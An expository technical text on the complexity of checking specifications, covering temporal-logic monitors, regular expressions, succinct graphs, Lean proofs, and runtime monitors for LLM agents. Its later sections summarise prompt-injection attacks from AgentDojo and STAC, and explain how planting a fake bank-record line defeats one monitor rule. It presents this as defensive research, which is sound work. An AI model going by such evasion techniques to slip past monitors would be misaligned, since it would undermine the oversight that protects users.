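| Decide whether any trace satisfies a formula | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Decide whether the trace so far settles the answer | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

For LTL, a program can do the slow step, building an automaton from the formula, before the trace begins. The time it then takes to process each event does not depend on how many events came before. For first-order temporal logic, no monitor can always detect a violation as soon as it becomes inevitable, but a monitor can still be sound, meaning that every violation it reports is real.

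### The memory needed to read a trace once

The backward method for LTL needs little memory because each column of the table depends only on the column to its right. A program that reads a stored trace backwards can keep just two columns, or 2q bits. A program that reads forwards doesn't yet have the later values, but it can record which of the 2^q sets of subformulas are still possible. For q = 15, this record takes 32,768 bits, or 4 kilobytes, for a trace of any length.

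Variables can make this impossible. An example is the rule that no approval number is used twice, where the numbers run from 1 to m. A program that has read part of a trace with no repeats must be in a different memory state for each possible set of used numbers. This is because any two different sets differ in some number c, and if the next event is an approval with number c, the rule is broken for the set that contains c but still holds for the other. There are 2^m sets, so the program needs at least m bits of memory.

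For a million possible numbers, the lower bound is 125 kilobytes, and a program that stores one bit per number needs hardly more. If the numbers have no upper limit, the memory must grow with the number of approvals. Unlike W[1]-hardness, this lower bound does not depend on a conjecture. It applies to every deterministic program that reads the trace once and always answers correctly, however short the specification is.

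A program that may reread the trace can use much less memory. For a trace of 200,000 events, it can compare every pair of events with two 18-bit pointers, but the 2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons take 20 seconds at a billion a second. Rereading also requires storing the whole trace.

A monitor's memory can also grow because its method is poor. Bauer and colleagues compared their monitor with one that rewrites the formula after each event to state what must still happen. On random traces of 100 events, the rewritten version of one test formula accumulated redundant copies of the same condition, while their monitor stayed about the same size. For another formula, both monitors grew because they had to store each value until a matching event arrived. Bauer and colleagues left open whether a program can recognise which formulas make every monitor grow.

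### Comparing several traces

Some specifications compare traces with each other. For example, a company may require that any two runs of a program delete the same files if they receive the same requests. No single trace can violate this rule. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties. HyperLTL, one language for expressing them, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula.

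Suppose there are m recorded traces of n events each, and the formula has k trace quantifiers. A program can try all m^k combinations. For each one, it lines up the k traces event by event and fills in the LTL table. This takes about q·n·m^k steps in total. With 1,000 traces of 200 events, q = 15 and a billion steps a second, comparing pairs takes 3 seconds, comparing triples takes 50 minutes, and comparing groups of four takes 35 days.

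A reduction from clique shows that k probably has to remain in the exponent. We give each agent a trace with one position for every agent in the graph. In agent 12's trace, position 12 is labeled "self", and the positions of agent 12's contacts are labeled "contact". Two agents exchanged messages exactly when some position is labeled "self" in the first agent's trace and "contact" in the second's. A formula can require this for every pair among k traces, and its length depends only on k. Checking such formulas on a set of recorded traces is therefore W[1]-hard.

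### Regular expressions on long texts

Many logs are plain text, and programmers search them with regular expressions, which are patterns built from characters by concatenation, choice and repetition. Ken Thompson's method checks a text of n characters against an expression of length q in about q·n steps. It reads the text once and keeps a list of the places in the expression that a partial match could have reached. The list has O(q) entries, no matter how many ways there are to match the text so far.

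Many widely used programs instead try one way of matching at a time and go back when it fails. *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026) describes how this caused an outage at the website Stack Overflow in 2016. A program was using an expression to find spaces at the end of a line, and one line had about 20,000 consecutive spaces that were not at its end. The program read all the spaces, failed to match, and started again from the next space, repeating this until it had made about 200 million checks. The algorithm was at fault, because the specification was short and Thompson's method would have been fast.

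Most programming languages also offer backreferences. A backreference requires the text to repeat whatever an earlier part of the expression matched. The following pattern finds an approval number that somebody used twice:

… approve #(D)ₓ; … approve #\x; …

Here the dots match any text, and D matches any string of digits. The brackets store that string in the variable x, and \x matches the same string again. Ordinary regular expressions cannot express this repetition when the string can be any length.

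Matching with backreferences is NP-complete in combined complexity, as *Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2019) recalls. According to Kumabe and Uezato, the best known general algorithm takes about q·n^(1+2k) steps for k variables and a text of n characters. Each variable holds a piece of the text, given by its start and end, so it has about n² possible values, and the current position in the text adds another factor of n. With one variable and a million characters, n³ is 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years at a billion steps a second.

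Backreferences can also express the clique query. Suppose a text lists all agents in order, as in <a1><a2><a3>, and then lists all pairs who exchanged messages, as in [a1-a2][a1-a5], sorted in the same order. For three agents, the pattern is

… <(N)ₓ> … <(N)ᵧ> … <(N)_z> … [\x-\y] … [\x-\z] … [\y-\z] …

where N matches any name and the brackets < > [ ] are part of the text. The pattern matches exactly when three agents all exchanged messages with one another. For k agents its length depends only on k, so matching is W[1]-hard in the length of the expression. Kumabe and Uezato strengthen this to W[2]-hardness.

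They also show that the exponent must be large for some fixed expressions if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, for each k there is an expression with k variables that no algorithm can match in n^(2k−ε) steps for any ε > 0. These expressions may use their variables any number of times.

Expressions that use only one backreference are much easier. Kumabe and Uezato give an algorithm for them that takes about n·log² n steps, but with a hidden factor of 2^O(q⁴), so it is mainly of theoretical interest. The pattern for repeated approval numbers is of this kind, but a table of the numbers already used is far simpler and needs only one pass. With two variables, each used once, a nearly linear algorithm for every expression would also give one for finding triangles in graphs. Whether nearly linear algorithms exist for expressions with a single variable used twice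 is an open question.

An expression with many variables is not necessarily hard to match. Kumabe and Uezato credit Markus Schmid with an algorithm whose exponent depends only on how many variables are active at once. An expression that stores a string, repeats it and then moves on to the next can therefore have many variables but a small exponent, just as a query for a long chain of messages can reuse a few variable names.

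Programmers often rewrite expressions that are slow to match. Kumabe and Uezato examine two reported security flaws involving essentially the same expression with a backreference, on which ordinary matching programs could take cubic time. One patch reduced this to quadratic time, the same kind of growth that caused an outage at Stack Overflow. The other made linear-time matching possible but changed which texts the expression matched.

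## Outputs that describe something larger than themselves

A trace lists its events, and a database lists its rows. Data complexity measures how the time or memory needed for a check grows with the length of such a list. But people want to check what a program, circuit or plan describes, which can be far larger than its text. A ten-line function, for example, determines a result for every possible input, but those results aren't listed in any file. Checking whether the function works means checking all of them.

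### A graph given by a circuit

An explicit representation of a graph lists its edges. A succinct representation gives the number of nodes, N, and a Boolean circuit that takes the numbers of two nodes in binary and outputs 1 if an edge joins them.

The log with seven teams, where agents wrote to everyone outside their own team and nobody inside it, has a short description of this kind. If agent x's team is determined by the remainder of x divided by 7, the circuit only has to compare two remainders. For agents with 64-bit numbers, the circuit needs at most a few thousand gates, while a table of all pairs would have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, entries. Most graphs have no such description, because there are far more graphs with N nodes than short circuits.

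The question "Does this graph have an edge?" can be written as the sentence ∃x ∃y Edge(x, y). If the graph is given explicitly, a program only has to check whether the list of edges is empty. Checking the same sentence is NP-complete when the graph is given by a circuit. The problem is in NP because a program can verify a proposed pair of nodes by running the circuit once.

The proof of hardness, adapted from *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016), starts from circuit satisfiability. This standard NP-complete problem asks whether a given circuit C outputs 1 for at least one input. Suppose C has m inputs:

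1. Take a graph with 2^(m+1) nodes, so that each node's number has m + 1 bits.
2. Build a circuit C′ that joins node 0 to a node y exactly when the first bit of y is 1 and C outputs 1 on the other m bits. C′ accepts the two nodes in either order and joins no other pairs.
3. If C outputs 1 on some input z, the graph has an edge between node 0 and the node whose number is 1 followed by z.
4. If the graph has an edge, one end is node 0, and the last m bits of the other end are an input on which C outputs 1.

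C′ needs only two copies of C and a few gates for each bit, so a program can write it in polynomial time. The graph has an edge exactly when C is satisfiable.

The sentence in this proof is fixed and has two variables. On explicit objects, its data complexity is in AC⁰, like that of every first-order sentence. Trying all pairs still takes about N² rounds, but N is now exponential in the length of the circuit. Restricting the shape of the object doesn't help. All edges in the graph meet at node 0, so its tree-depth is at most 2, but the linear-time theorems for such graphs only guarantee time linear in N.

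Sentences that alternate between "some" and "every" can be harder still. They lead to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes within PSPACE. NP allows one block of "there is", and each further level adds another block of "for every" or "there is". Geniet, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2026) report in *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions* that, for every level, there is a fixed first-order sentence whose checking problem on succinct graphs is complete for that level.

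### How general the hardness is

Galperin and Wigderson (1983) began the study of these problems in *Succinct representations of graphs* and could find no "nontrivial" one solvable in polynomial time. They proved NP-hardness for a large class of properties that a graph can gain from one well-placed edge.

The query for three agents who all exchanged messages with one another is an example. If one agent, the hub, exchanged messages with everyone and there were no other messages, the query is false. Now suppose the circuit also joins another agent, v, to every agent z on which C outputs 1. Any such z forms a triangle with v and the hub, so the query becomes true exactly when C is satisfiable.

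In 1986, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the theory to problems that are already NP-complete on explicit graphs. Finding a clique of size k, with k as part of the input, becomes NEXPTIME-complete when the graph is given succinctly. The proof encodes the run of an exponential-time machine as an exponentially long Boolean formula, which is so regular that a short circuit can compute any clause from its number. Extending the result to cliques requires a reduction in which a program can compute each bit of the new graph from a few bits of the formula. Almost all known NP-complete problems have such a reduction, according to the 2016 survey. Since PTIME differs from NEXPTIME, these succinct problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not PTIME equals NP.

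Gamard, Guillon and colleagues (2023) proved a general theorem in *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* about checking a fixed sentence of monadic second-order logic on graphs described by circuits. The problem is NP-hard or coNP-hard if, for some bound on treewidth, infinitely many graphs within the bound satisfy the sentence and infinitely many do not. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has a certificate.

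In outline, their proof divides the nodes into equal groups, one for each input of C. If C outputs 1 on an input, the nodes in its group form a copy of a graph that makes the sentence true whatever the rest looks like. Otherwise they form a copy of a graph that leaves the sentence false. For some sentences, the proof swaps "true" and "false", which gives coNP-hardness. The full proof also glues some of the copies together.

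The theorem does not cover every sentence. Gamard and colleagues construct a first-order sentence that, under plausible assumptions, is neither NP-hard nor coNP-hard and cannot be checked in constant time either. Advance knowledge about the object can also make a hard question easy. In an example from Geniet and colleagues, the graph is guaranteed to have either all possible edges or none, so a program can tell which by picking any two nodes and running the circuit once.

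The problem can also become easier when the edges are described in a more restricted form than an arbitrary circuit. Suppose the description is a formula made of terms joined by "or", where each term requires certain bits of x and y to have certain values. Each term then joins everyone who matches one pattern to everyone who matches another, so two agents per term, one for each pattern, reach everybody who has a contact. Finding the smallest group that reaches everyone then mainly requires counting the agents without contacts. The 2016 survey lists this dominating set problem as PP-complete, where PP is a class of counting problems within PSPACE. For circuits in general, it is NEXPTIME-complete.

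Plans can be succinct in the same way. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, treats macro plans as compact descriptions of long sequences of actions. A macro is a named sequence that other macros can reuse. If the first macro contains two actions and each of 39 further macros uses the previous one twice, the last expands to 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², actions.

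Even so, the specification "no deletion until an approval" is easy to check on this plan. For each macro, a program records whether an approval comes first, a deletion comes first, or neither occurs. It computes this from the records for the macro's parts, so 40 records are enough. The same approach works for any specification that a fixed automaton can check. Reactive plans, which compute each action from the current situation, have no such repeated parts to summarise.

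### One line about every input

"This function returns a sorted list for every input" is a one-line specification, but its quantifier ranges over inputs that appear nowhere in the function's text. The number of inputs grows quickly with their length:

| Input | Number of inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| A list of two | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |
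| A list of ten | 4.6 × 10¹⁹² | 10¹⁷⁶ years |

If the inputs have a fixed length and the function has a time limit, this is again a question about a circuit. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) recalls the standard argument for turning the record of a polynomial-time computation into a circuit, much as Immerman turned one into a fixpoint query. Further gates can compare neighbouring elements of the returned list and output 1 if any neighbouring pair is out of order. The function meets the specification exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1.

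For functions in general, this problem is coNP-complete. A single input on which a function fails proves that the function is wrong. No known form of evidence is short for every correct function, and if there were one that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP.

The numbers in the table are for brute force, and a particular function may be much easier to check. Suppose a function is meant to sort ten numbers through a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are out of order. Testing it on the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists of zeros and ones is enough. If the function fails on some list, it returns a larger number b before a smaller number a. Replacing every input number that is at least b with 1, and the rest with 0, gives a list on which the function also fails, because it returns a 1 before a 0.

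A program's text gives its transitions only implicitly. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) distinguishes this from an explicit description for programs with registers. Each bit of memory can double the number of states, so a method that takes time linear in the length of an explicit list of states can take time exponential in the length of the program's text.

If programs may run for any length of time, Rice's theorem rules out a general method. When a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For the sorting specification, the proof takes any program P and writes a function that runs P and then sorts its input correctly. This function returns a sorted list for every input exactly when P halts, so a general checker would solve the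 halting problem.

Trying every input to a circuit eventually gives the right answer, but no method can give the right answer for every unrestricted program, even with unlimited time. The theorem does not rule out proving that one particular function sorts.

### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof is an explicit object, even when its theorem concerns infinitely many inputs. A proof about a sorting function might show that inserting a number in the right place keeps a sorted list sorted, then conclude by induction that the function works for lists of every length. Each step follows by a fixed rule from statements already established, so the checker needs only those statements and the rule. Checking a million steps, at a thousand operations each, takes about a second, though finding the proof may have taken far longer.

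In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. A proof checker catches errors like a wrong sign, but three withdrawals after one day are too few to compare the reliability of the two groups.

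In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says that 300 main results were formalised. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the share as about 42% of the main results. The figures agree if this is a share of the 719 remaining manuscripts, which gives about 302, but not if it is a share of the 372 families, which gives about 156.

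### What the checker's work depends on

How long a proof takes to check depends on the number of steps, the size of the statements in them and the computation each step requires. File length is a poor guide to all three. People writing Lean proofs often use short commands that search for an argument, and Lean expands these into a full proof, which can be much longer. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. Those 17 hours include writing the formal proof, so they don't show how long the final check took.

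A single step can also require a large computation to check. Lean accepts two expressions as equal if they evaluate to the same result, and the checker may have to evaluate them. For example, one could define a function that tries every group of eight agents in the log with seven teams, and then claim in one line that it returns "no". Checking that line requires running the 760-year search.

A longer proof of the same claim takes much less computation to check. It lists the team of each of the 1,000 agents and verifies that the roughly 71,000 pairs within teams exchanged no messages, which is enough because any eight agents include two from the same team. Lean proofs can also use compiled code for a computation, which is faster, but the result then depends on the compiler being correct.

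The checker also has to confirm that the proof is complete. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap and fill it later. When OpenAI published solutions to ten other problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no such gaps. An author can also add an assumption as an axiom, so a reader should have Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on.

Even a complete proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. A function that always returns the empty list provably satisfies "returns a sorted list for every input", because that specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input. Differences can be harder to notice when they come from Lean's own definitions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

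Lee warns that some formalisations are incorrect and mentions earlier problems with the one for Navier–Stokes. To detect such a mistake, a mathematician can skip the proof but has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. These take a few lines for the sorting function, but for Navier–Stokes they include the equations, the conditions on the fluid's initial state and the definition of a solution.

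## Checking AI agents' traces with formal monitors and language models

An agent's trace lists everything it contains, unlike a circuit or a function, and most of the rules that researchers check on such traces have one variable or none. The large exponent therefore hardly matters in the systems described here. Deciding whether the atomic conditions hold is harder, especially when they concern the meaning of a text.

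### Languages for rules about agents

Dantas and colleagues, who surveyed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, report that temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying what agents based on large language models may do. They define a safety property as a formula of LTL, computation tree logic, or probabilistic computation tree logic. Computation tree logic can also state that something holds on some or all possible continuations of a run, and the probabilistic version can state how likely that is. These additions make no difference for a recorded trace, which has only one continuation, so a program can check the formula in about q·n steps by filling in a table.

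Writing the formula can be harder than checking a trace against it. If the formula mistranslates the intended rule, even a correct checker would check the trace against the wrong rule. The survey cites a benchmark on which language models translated English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that converts each LTL rule into an automaton before the agent starts. The rules' atomic conditions are exact tests, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how often the agent has called a tool. For each call, the program evaluates the tests and moves the automaton to its next state. The same automaton can block a call before it runs or grade a finished trace.

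These rules have no quantified variables. The automaton would need about 100 states to check a limit such as "at most 100 refunds", so a counter outside it handles such limits. But a rule that every file must be approved before it is deleted quantifies over files. To check it for 50,000 files, the program would have to store a separate value for each one.

Other systems use different languages. Xiao and colleagues mention Agent-C, which gives the trace to a constraint solver at every call, and FORGE, which uses Datalog, a database language whose rules can refer to themselves. They note that FORGE's rules can require that an event happened earlier, but not that one will happen later.

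### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds quantifiers to LTL. Each variable ranges over a list of values that a program extracts from the trace, such as the files the agent read. To check that every x in the list satisfies A, the program makes one copy of A for each value and checks the copies separately. With k nested quantifiers over lists of m values, it makes m^k copies, so the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of variables, as with nested loops.

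Their main benchmark does not use this feature. It has 12 kinds of task, such as calling a tool for each item in a list and adding up the results, and the correct sequences have 2 to 50 calls. A program derives the rules from the correct sequence. The rules specify which tools the agent must call, with which arguments, how many times and in what order, and none has a quantified variable. A longer sequence produces more rules, so the specification grows with the trace instead of staying short. With at most 50 calls, checking still takes very little computation.

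When AgentLTL guards a running agent, it checks the trace so far before each new call, so over 50 calls it goes over 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 calls in total. It could also become slow on long traces because the published evaluator is a plain recursion that does not store the values it has computed. For "always, if A then eventually B", it may search the rest of the trace again from every event. On 200,000 events, that is up to 2 × 10¹⁰ checks, while storing the values in a table with one row for each part of the formula and one column for each event would take about a million cells.

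Seven language models each completed 360 runs in which AgentLTL did not block any calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final number in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Some of these failures may be harmless, since models sometimes made calls in parallel that the procedure required in sequence. When AgentLTL blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the model, the average compliance score rose for five models and fell for two.

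A separate experiment checks 1,917 traces against a rule with one variable. The agents had to find where a function or class is defined in one of 16 collections of Python code. Under the rule, every file path, function name and other identifier in the answer must appear in a file the agent opened. A program can check this by collecting the names in those files and looking up each name from the answer, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the trace and the answer. Elkoussy and Perez put the cost at approximately zero.

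Checking the rule takes little computation, but the rule is a poor measure of how well the evidence supports an answer. An answer such as "I don't know" passes because it contains no names. When the instructions required strict use of evidence, 91.7% of the largest model's passing answers were refusals. Long answers fail too easily, because a single unmatched name is enough. One answer failed although 53 of its 76 names matched.

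### One variable on AgentDojo and STAC

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly, the monitor that keeps a table for each temporal part of a formula, to check recorded attacks against first-order temporal rules. The attacks came from two sources, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other texts that an agent reads. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful action.

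They wrote five general rules covering destructive actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out and changing settings. Each rule has the same form as the approval rule for deleted files, with one quantified variable. For STAC, the variable stands for the chain's number, so an approval counts for any later action in the same chain.

The traces MonPoly reads are very short because calls that match no rule are removed first. In one chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, asks for confirmation and deletes the record. The first two calls are removed, so only an approval and a destructive action remain. The log for all 483 chains has 357 entries, fewer than one per chain.

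MonPoly processed this log at 52,000 to 179,000 events a second, taking 2 to 7 milliseconds. On a log from AgentDojo, it reached about 800,000 events a second. It used 8 to 14 megabytes of memory. With one variable, a table has at most one row per identifier. If the AgentDojo speed held for the invented log of 200,000 events, one pass would take a quarter of a second.

The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

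We can learn little about temporal logic from these figures, because the AgentDojo traces contain no approvals. The user writes one message and then has no chance to approve anything. "Approved earlier" is therefore always false, and the rules flag every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. In τ-bench, a benchmark where users talk with the agent throughout, 1,039 of 1,980 traces contain an approval before the agent changes anything.

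For bank transfers, the traces do contain useful history. A second rule therefore flags a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field:

| When the rule flags a transfer | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flags that one planted line removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Recipient not seen earlier in such a field | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
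| Recipient not returned by the agent's own lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The single-model comparison has only 25 harmless runs, but the second rule also helped in 700 harmless banking runs from many models, where it removed 75 false alarms and added none.

An attacker who can write text into the trace can defeat this rule by adding a line that looks like a bank record. The third rule prevents this by accepting a recipient only if the name came back from a lookup the agent requested. It does not help if the attacker can forge such a lookup or control the tool that answers it. All three rules are short and quick to check, and the last two give the same results on traces without a planted line.

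### Containment through a chain

Suppose a company forbids agents to send any file in the folder "Private" or in its subfolders at any depth. If the log records only which folder directly contains each item, a program has to follow a chain of folders of unknown length to check this rule. First-order formulas cannot express this, even with time operators such as "eventually" and "once", because those operators move along the events, and the whole chain of folders exists at a single moment.

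In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) ask whether a medical record could reach a computer where it is not allowed, in a network of computers connected by channels. They argue that no fixed formula of metric first-order temporal logic expresses this for networks of every size.

For a known network, an engineer can list the possible paths, but the list can be long. If ten computers are all connected to each other, there are 109,601 ways to get from one to another without visiting any computer twice. A new channel can also make the list out of date. The engineer can instead set a maximum path length and write a shorter formula that is evaluated on the current channels, but the formula will miss any longer path.

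The temporal logic cannot express this condition, but an ordinary graph search can check it by following all the channels in nearly linear time. Kekatos and colleagues run such a search outside the temporal logic and combine its result with the other checks. Fixpoint languages, including Datalog, can express the condition directly.

Hyperproperties, which compare several traces, are another gap, as Elkoussy and Perez note for AgentLTL.

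### Deciding whether an atomic condition holds

The theory of model checking assumes that a program can look up each atomic condition in a table. This holds for a condition such as Msg(a12, a305), but before a program can look up "this message discloses a secret", somebody has to read the message and record the answer in the table. The complexity bounds do not include this work.

Even simple conditions can go wrong at this stage. Kekatos and colleagues classified tool calls by searching their names for keywords. One keyword for approvals was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack", so the program treated 595 calls such as "invite_user_to_slack" as approvals. These suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this raised detection on the tasks that use the messaging service Slack from 40.3% to 63.9%.

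Four monitors, including one with a computer-verified algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the logic itself caused no such problems. But across four ways of classifying the tools, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the false alarm rate on harmless runs ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

Keywords don't help when the harm depends on what a text means, as it does in about 29% of the STAC cases. The researchers also tried the rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which many of the harms are privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. The rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones, too small a difference to be of much use.

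A language model can judge such conditions, but each judgment requires a call to the model. The number of calls depends on how many elements each condition mentions. "This message discloses a secret" mentions one message, so 70,000 messages need 70,000 calls. "These two agents coordinated" mentions two agents, so 1,000 agents need 499,500 calls, one for each pair. Once the program has stored the answers, it needs no more calls to search for eight agents who all coordinated with one another, though the search may still take very long.

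### Contradictions in a report with 1,000 claims

Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, and a language model has to decide for each pair whether the two claims contradict each other.

| What the model compares | Number of calls | Time at one call a second |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Pairs | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| Triples | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |

Checking every pair of claims can miss an inconsistency in the report. For example, it may contain three claims: every agent in the finance team had access to a file, agent 12 was in the finance team, and agent 12 had no access to the file. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

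The calls can run in parallel, so errors may be a bigger problem than time. If the model wrongly reports a contradiction for 0.1% of the consistent pairs, it produces about 500 false alarms. If the report has ten real contradictions and the model finds them all, somebody has to read about 510 alarms, of which 2% are real.

The expected number of false alarms is below one only if the model's error rate is below about two in a million. If a model makes no mistakes on N randomly chosen consistent pairs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate below two in a million would therefore require about 1.5 million such pairs with reliable labels, and no mistakes on any of them.

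Asking the model several times helps only if its errors are independent. With an error rate of 0.1% and five independent votes, the majority would be wrong for about one pair in 100 million. But a model that misjudges two sentences will often repeat its mistake when it reads them again. Five votes per pair also raise the number of calls to about 2.5 million.

A program can avoid most of the calls by changing the atomic condition. It can ask the model to turn each claim into a record with a subject, a property and a value, which takes 1,000 calls, and then use a database query to find records with the same subject and property but different values. Alternatively, the model can sort the claims into topics and compare only claims on the same topic. With 50 topics of 20 claims each, there are 9,500 pairs, and an error rate of 0.1% gives nine or ten false alarms. Both methods can miss contradictions,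 for instance when two claims use different names for the same thing or end up under different topics.

### Judges that read a whole trace

The other option is to give the model the whole report and ask for one verdict. If an average claim takes 50 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), the report has 50,000 tokens. Sending each pair of claims separately takes about 50 million, a thousand times as many. With a single prompt, however, the model has to find the relevant pairs itself.

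Elkoussy and Perez compared such a judge with their rule about names in opened files. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the question, the results of the tool calls and the answer from each trace, and asked whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. They asked five times for each of the 1,917 traces, for a total of 9,585 calls, and took the majority verdict.

The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of the traces, only slightly more than expected by chance. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%, so both rejected most of them. Two unrelated tests with these rates would agree on about 75% of the traces. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

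Most of the answers that the judge accepted failed the rule. By Elkoussy and Perez's percentages, the judge accepted about 123 answers, and at most about 47 of those can have passed the rule. This contradicts their conclusion that the judge treated the rule as necessary but not sufficient, accepting only answers that passed it, but not all of them.

Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which let the judge count any tool result as evidence, including a list of file names, while the rule counted only files that the agent had opened. We can't tell which was right more often without human labels for whether each answer had support in its trace.

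The same model also judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the traces, and the researchers could check its judgments against the true locations in the code. Under the ordinary instructions, 87.5% of the answers it accepted from the largest model were correct, compared with about 50% of all that model's answers. For the smallest model, the figures were 11.5% and 10.9%, so the judge's approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

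These two experiments do not isolate the effect of seeing the trace, since the judge also had to answer a different question. They do not measure the effect of trace length either, because Elkoussy and Perez divide their results by model and instructions, not by length. To measure it, one could add harmless events to a trace while keeping the violation and the question the same. The judge would have to see every event in full, because a summary of a longer trace might leave out the violation.

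Asking for a verdict on each step would also let the judge assess one event at a time, but it would create more opportunities for false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, about 87% of harmless traces with 200 steps would contain at least one false alarm.

### Pairs and triples in one pass of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a component called an attention head compares every token with the others, gives each a weight and computes a weighted average of the information they carry. This makes it easy to find pairs of related tokens, but finding triples is harder, at least for a single layer.

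Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved this in 2023 for a simple problem about numbers. Each of n tokens carries a whole number from 0 to M − 1. The pair problem is to decide, for each token, whether its number and another token's number add up to a multiple of M. The triple problem is to decide whether its number and those of two other tokens do.

One head can solve the pair problem. Each number x becomes the angle 2πx/M, and the head computes the cosine of the sum of two angles. The cosine is 1 if the sum of the two numbers is divisible by M, and smaller otherwise. Multiplying the cosines by a large factor gives nearly all the weight to matching tokens. If there is no match, an extra token with a score just below 1 receives that weight. The head's size does not need to grow with n, but its numbers need about log M bits of precision.

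A single layer that solves the triple problem must grow with the length n of the text. If it has H heads, each working with m numbers of p bits, then m·p·H must be at least proportional to n/log log n. In the proof, two people each hold half of the tokens. They could compute the layer's output for the first token by exchanging only a summary from each head, which takes roughly m·p·H bits. But one can choose the tokens so that the first belongs to a matching triple exactly when the two people's secret lists share an item. By a known theorem, they need to exchange about n bits to find that out.

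This result is separate from W[1]-hardness. It does not rest on a conjecture, and it concerns groups of three tokens rather than groups of any size k. An ordinary program can solve the triple problem in about n² steps, which takes a few seconds for 50,000 tokens.

The theorem also does not show that existing models fail at this task. A layer with 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has m·p·H = 131,072. For 50,000 tokens, n/log log n is about 12,600, so the layer meets the bound unless the hidden constant is large. Real models also have many layers, and Sanford and his colleagues only conjectured that a similar limit holds for several layers.

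In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a different kind of limit, which applies to a full pass through all layers. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can be simulated by constant-depth circuits with gates that count how many of their inputs are 1. The class of problems these circuits solve, TC⁰, contains AC⁰, so the result does not show that any fixed first-order sentence is beyond such a transformer.

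Following a chain of folders to its top is a LOGSPACE-complete problem. Unless TC⁰ equals LOGSPACE, which nobody has ruled out, no transformer of this kind can do it in one pass for chains of every length.

A model that writes intermediate steps makes a new pass for every token, so it can name a folder, then the folder that contains it, and so on up to the top. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers allowed to write polynomially many steps can solve every problem in PTIME. Their result proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training finds them.
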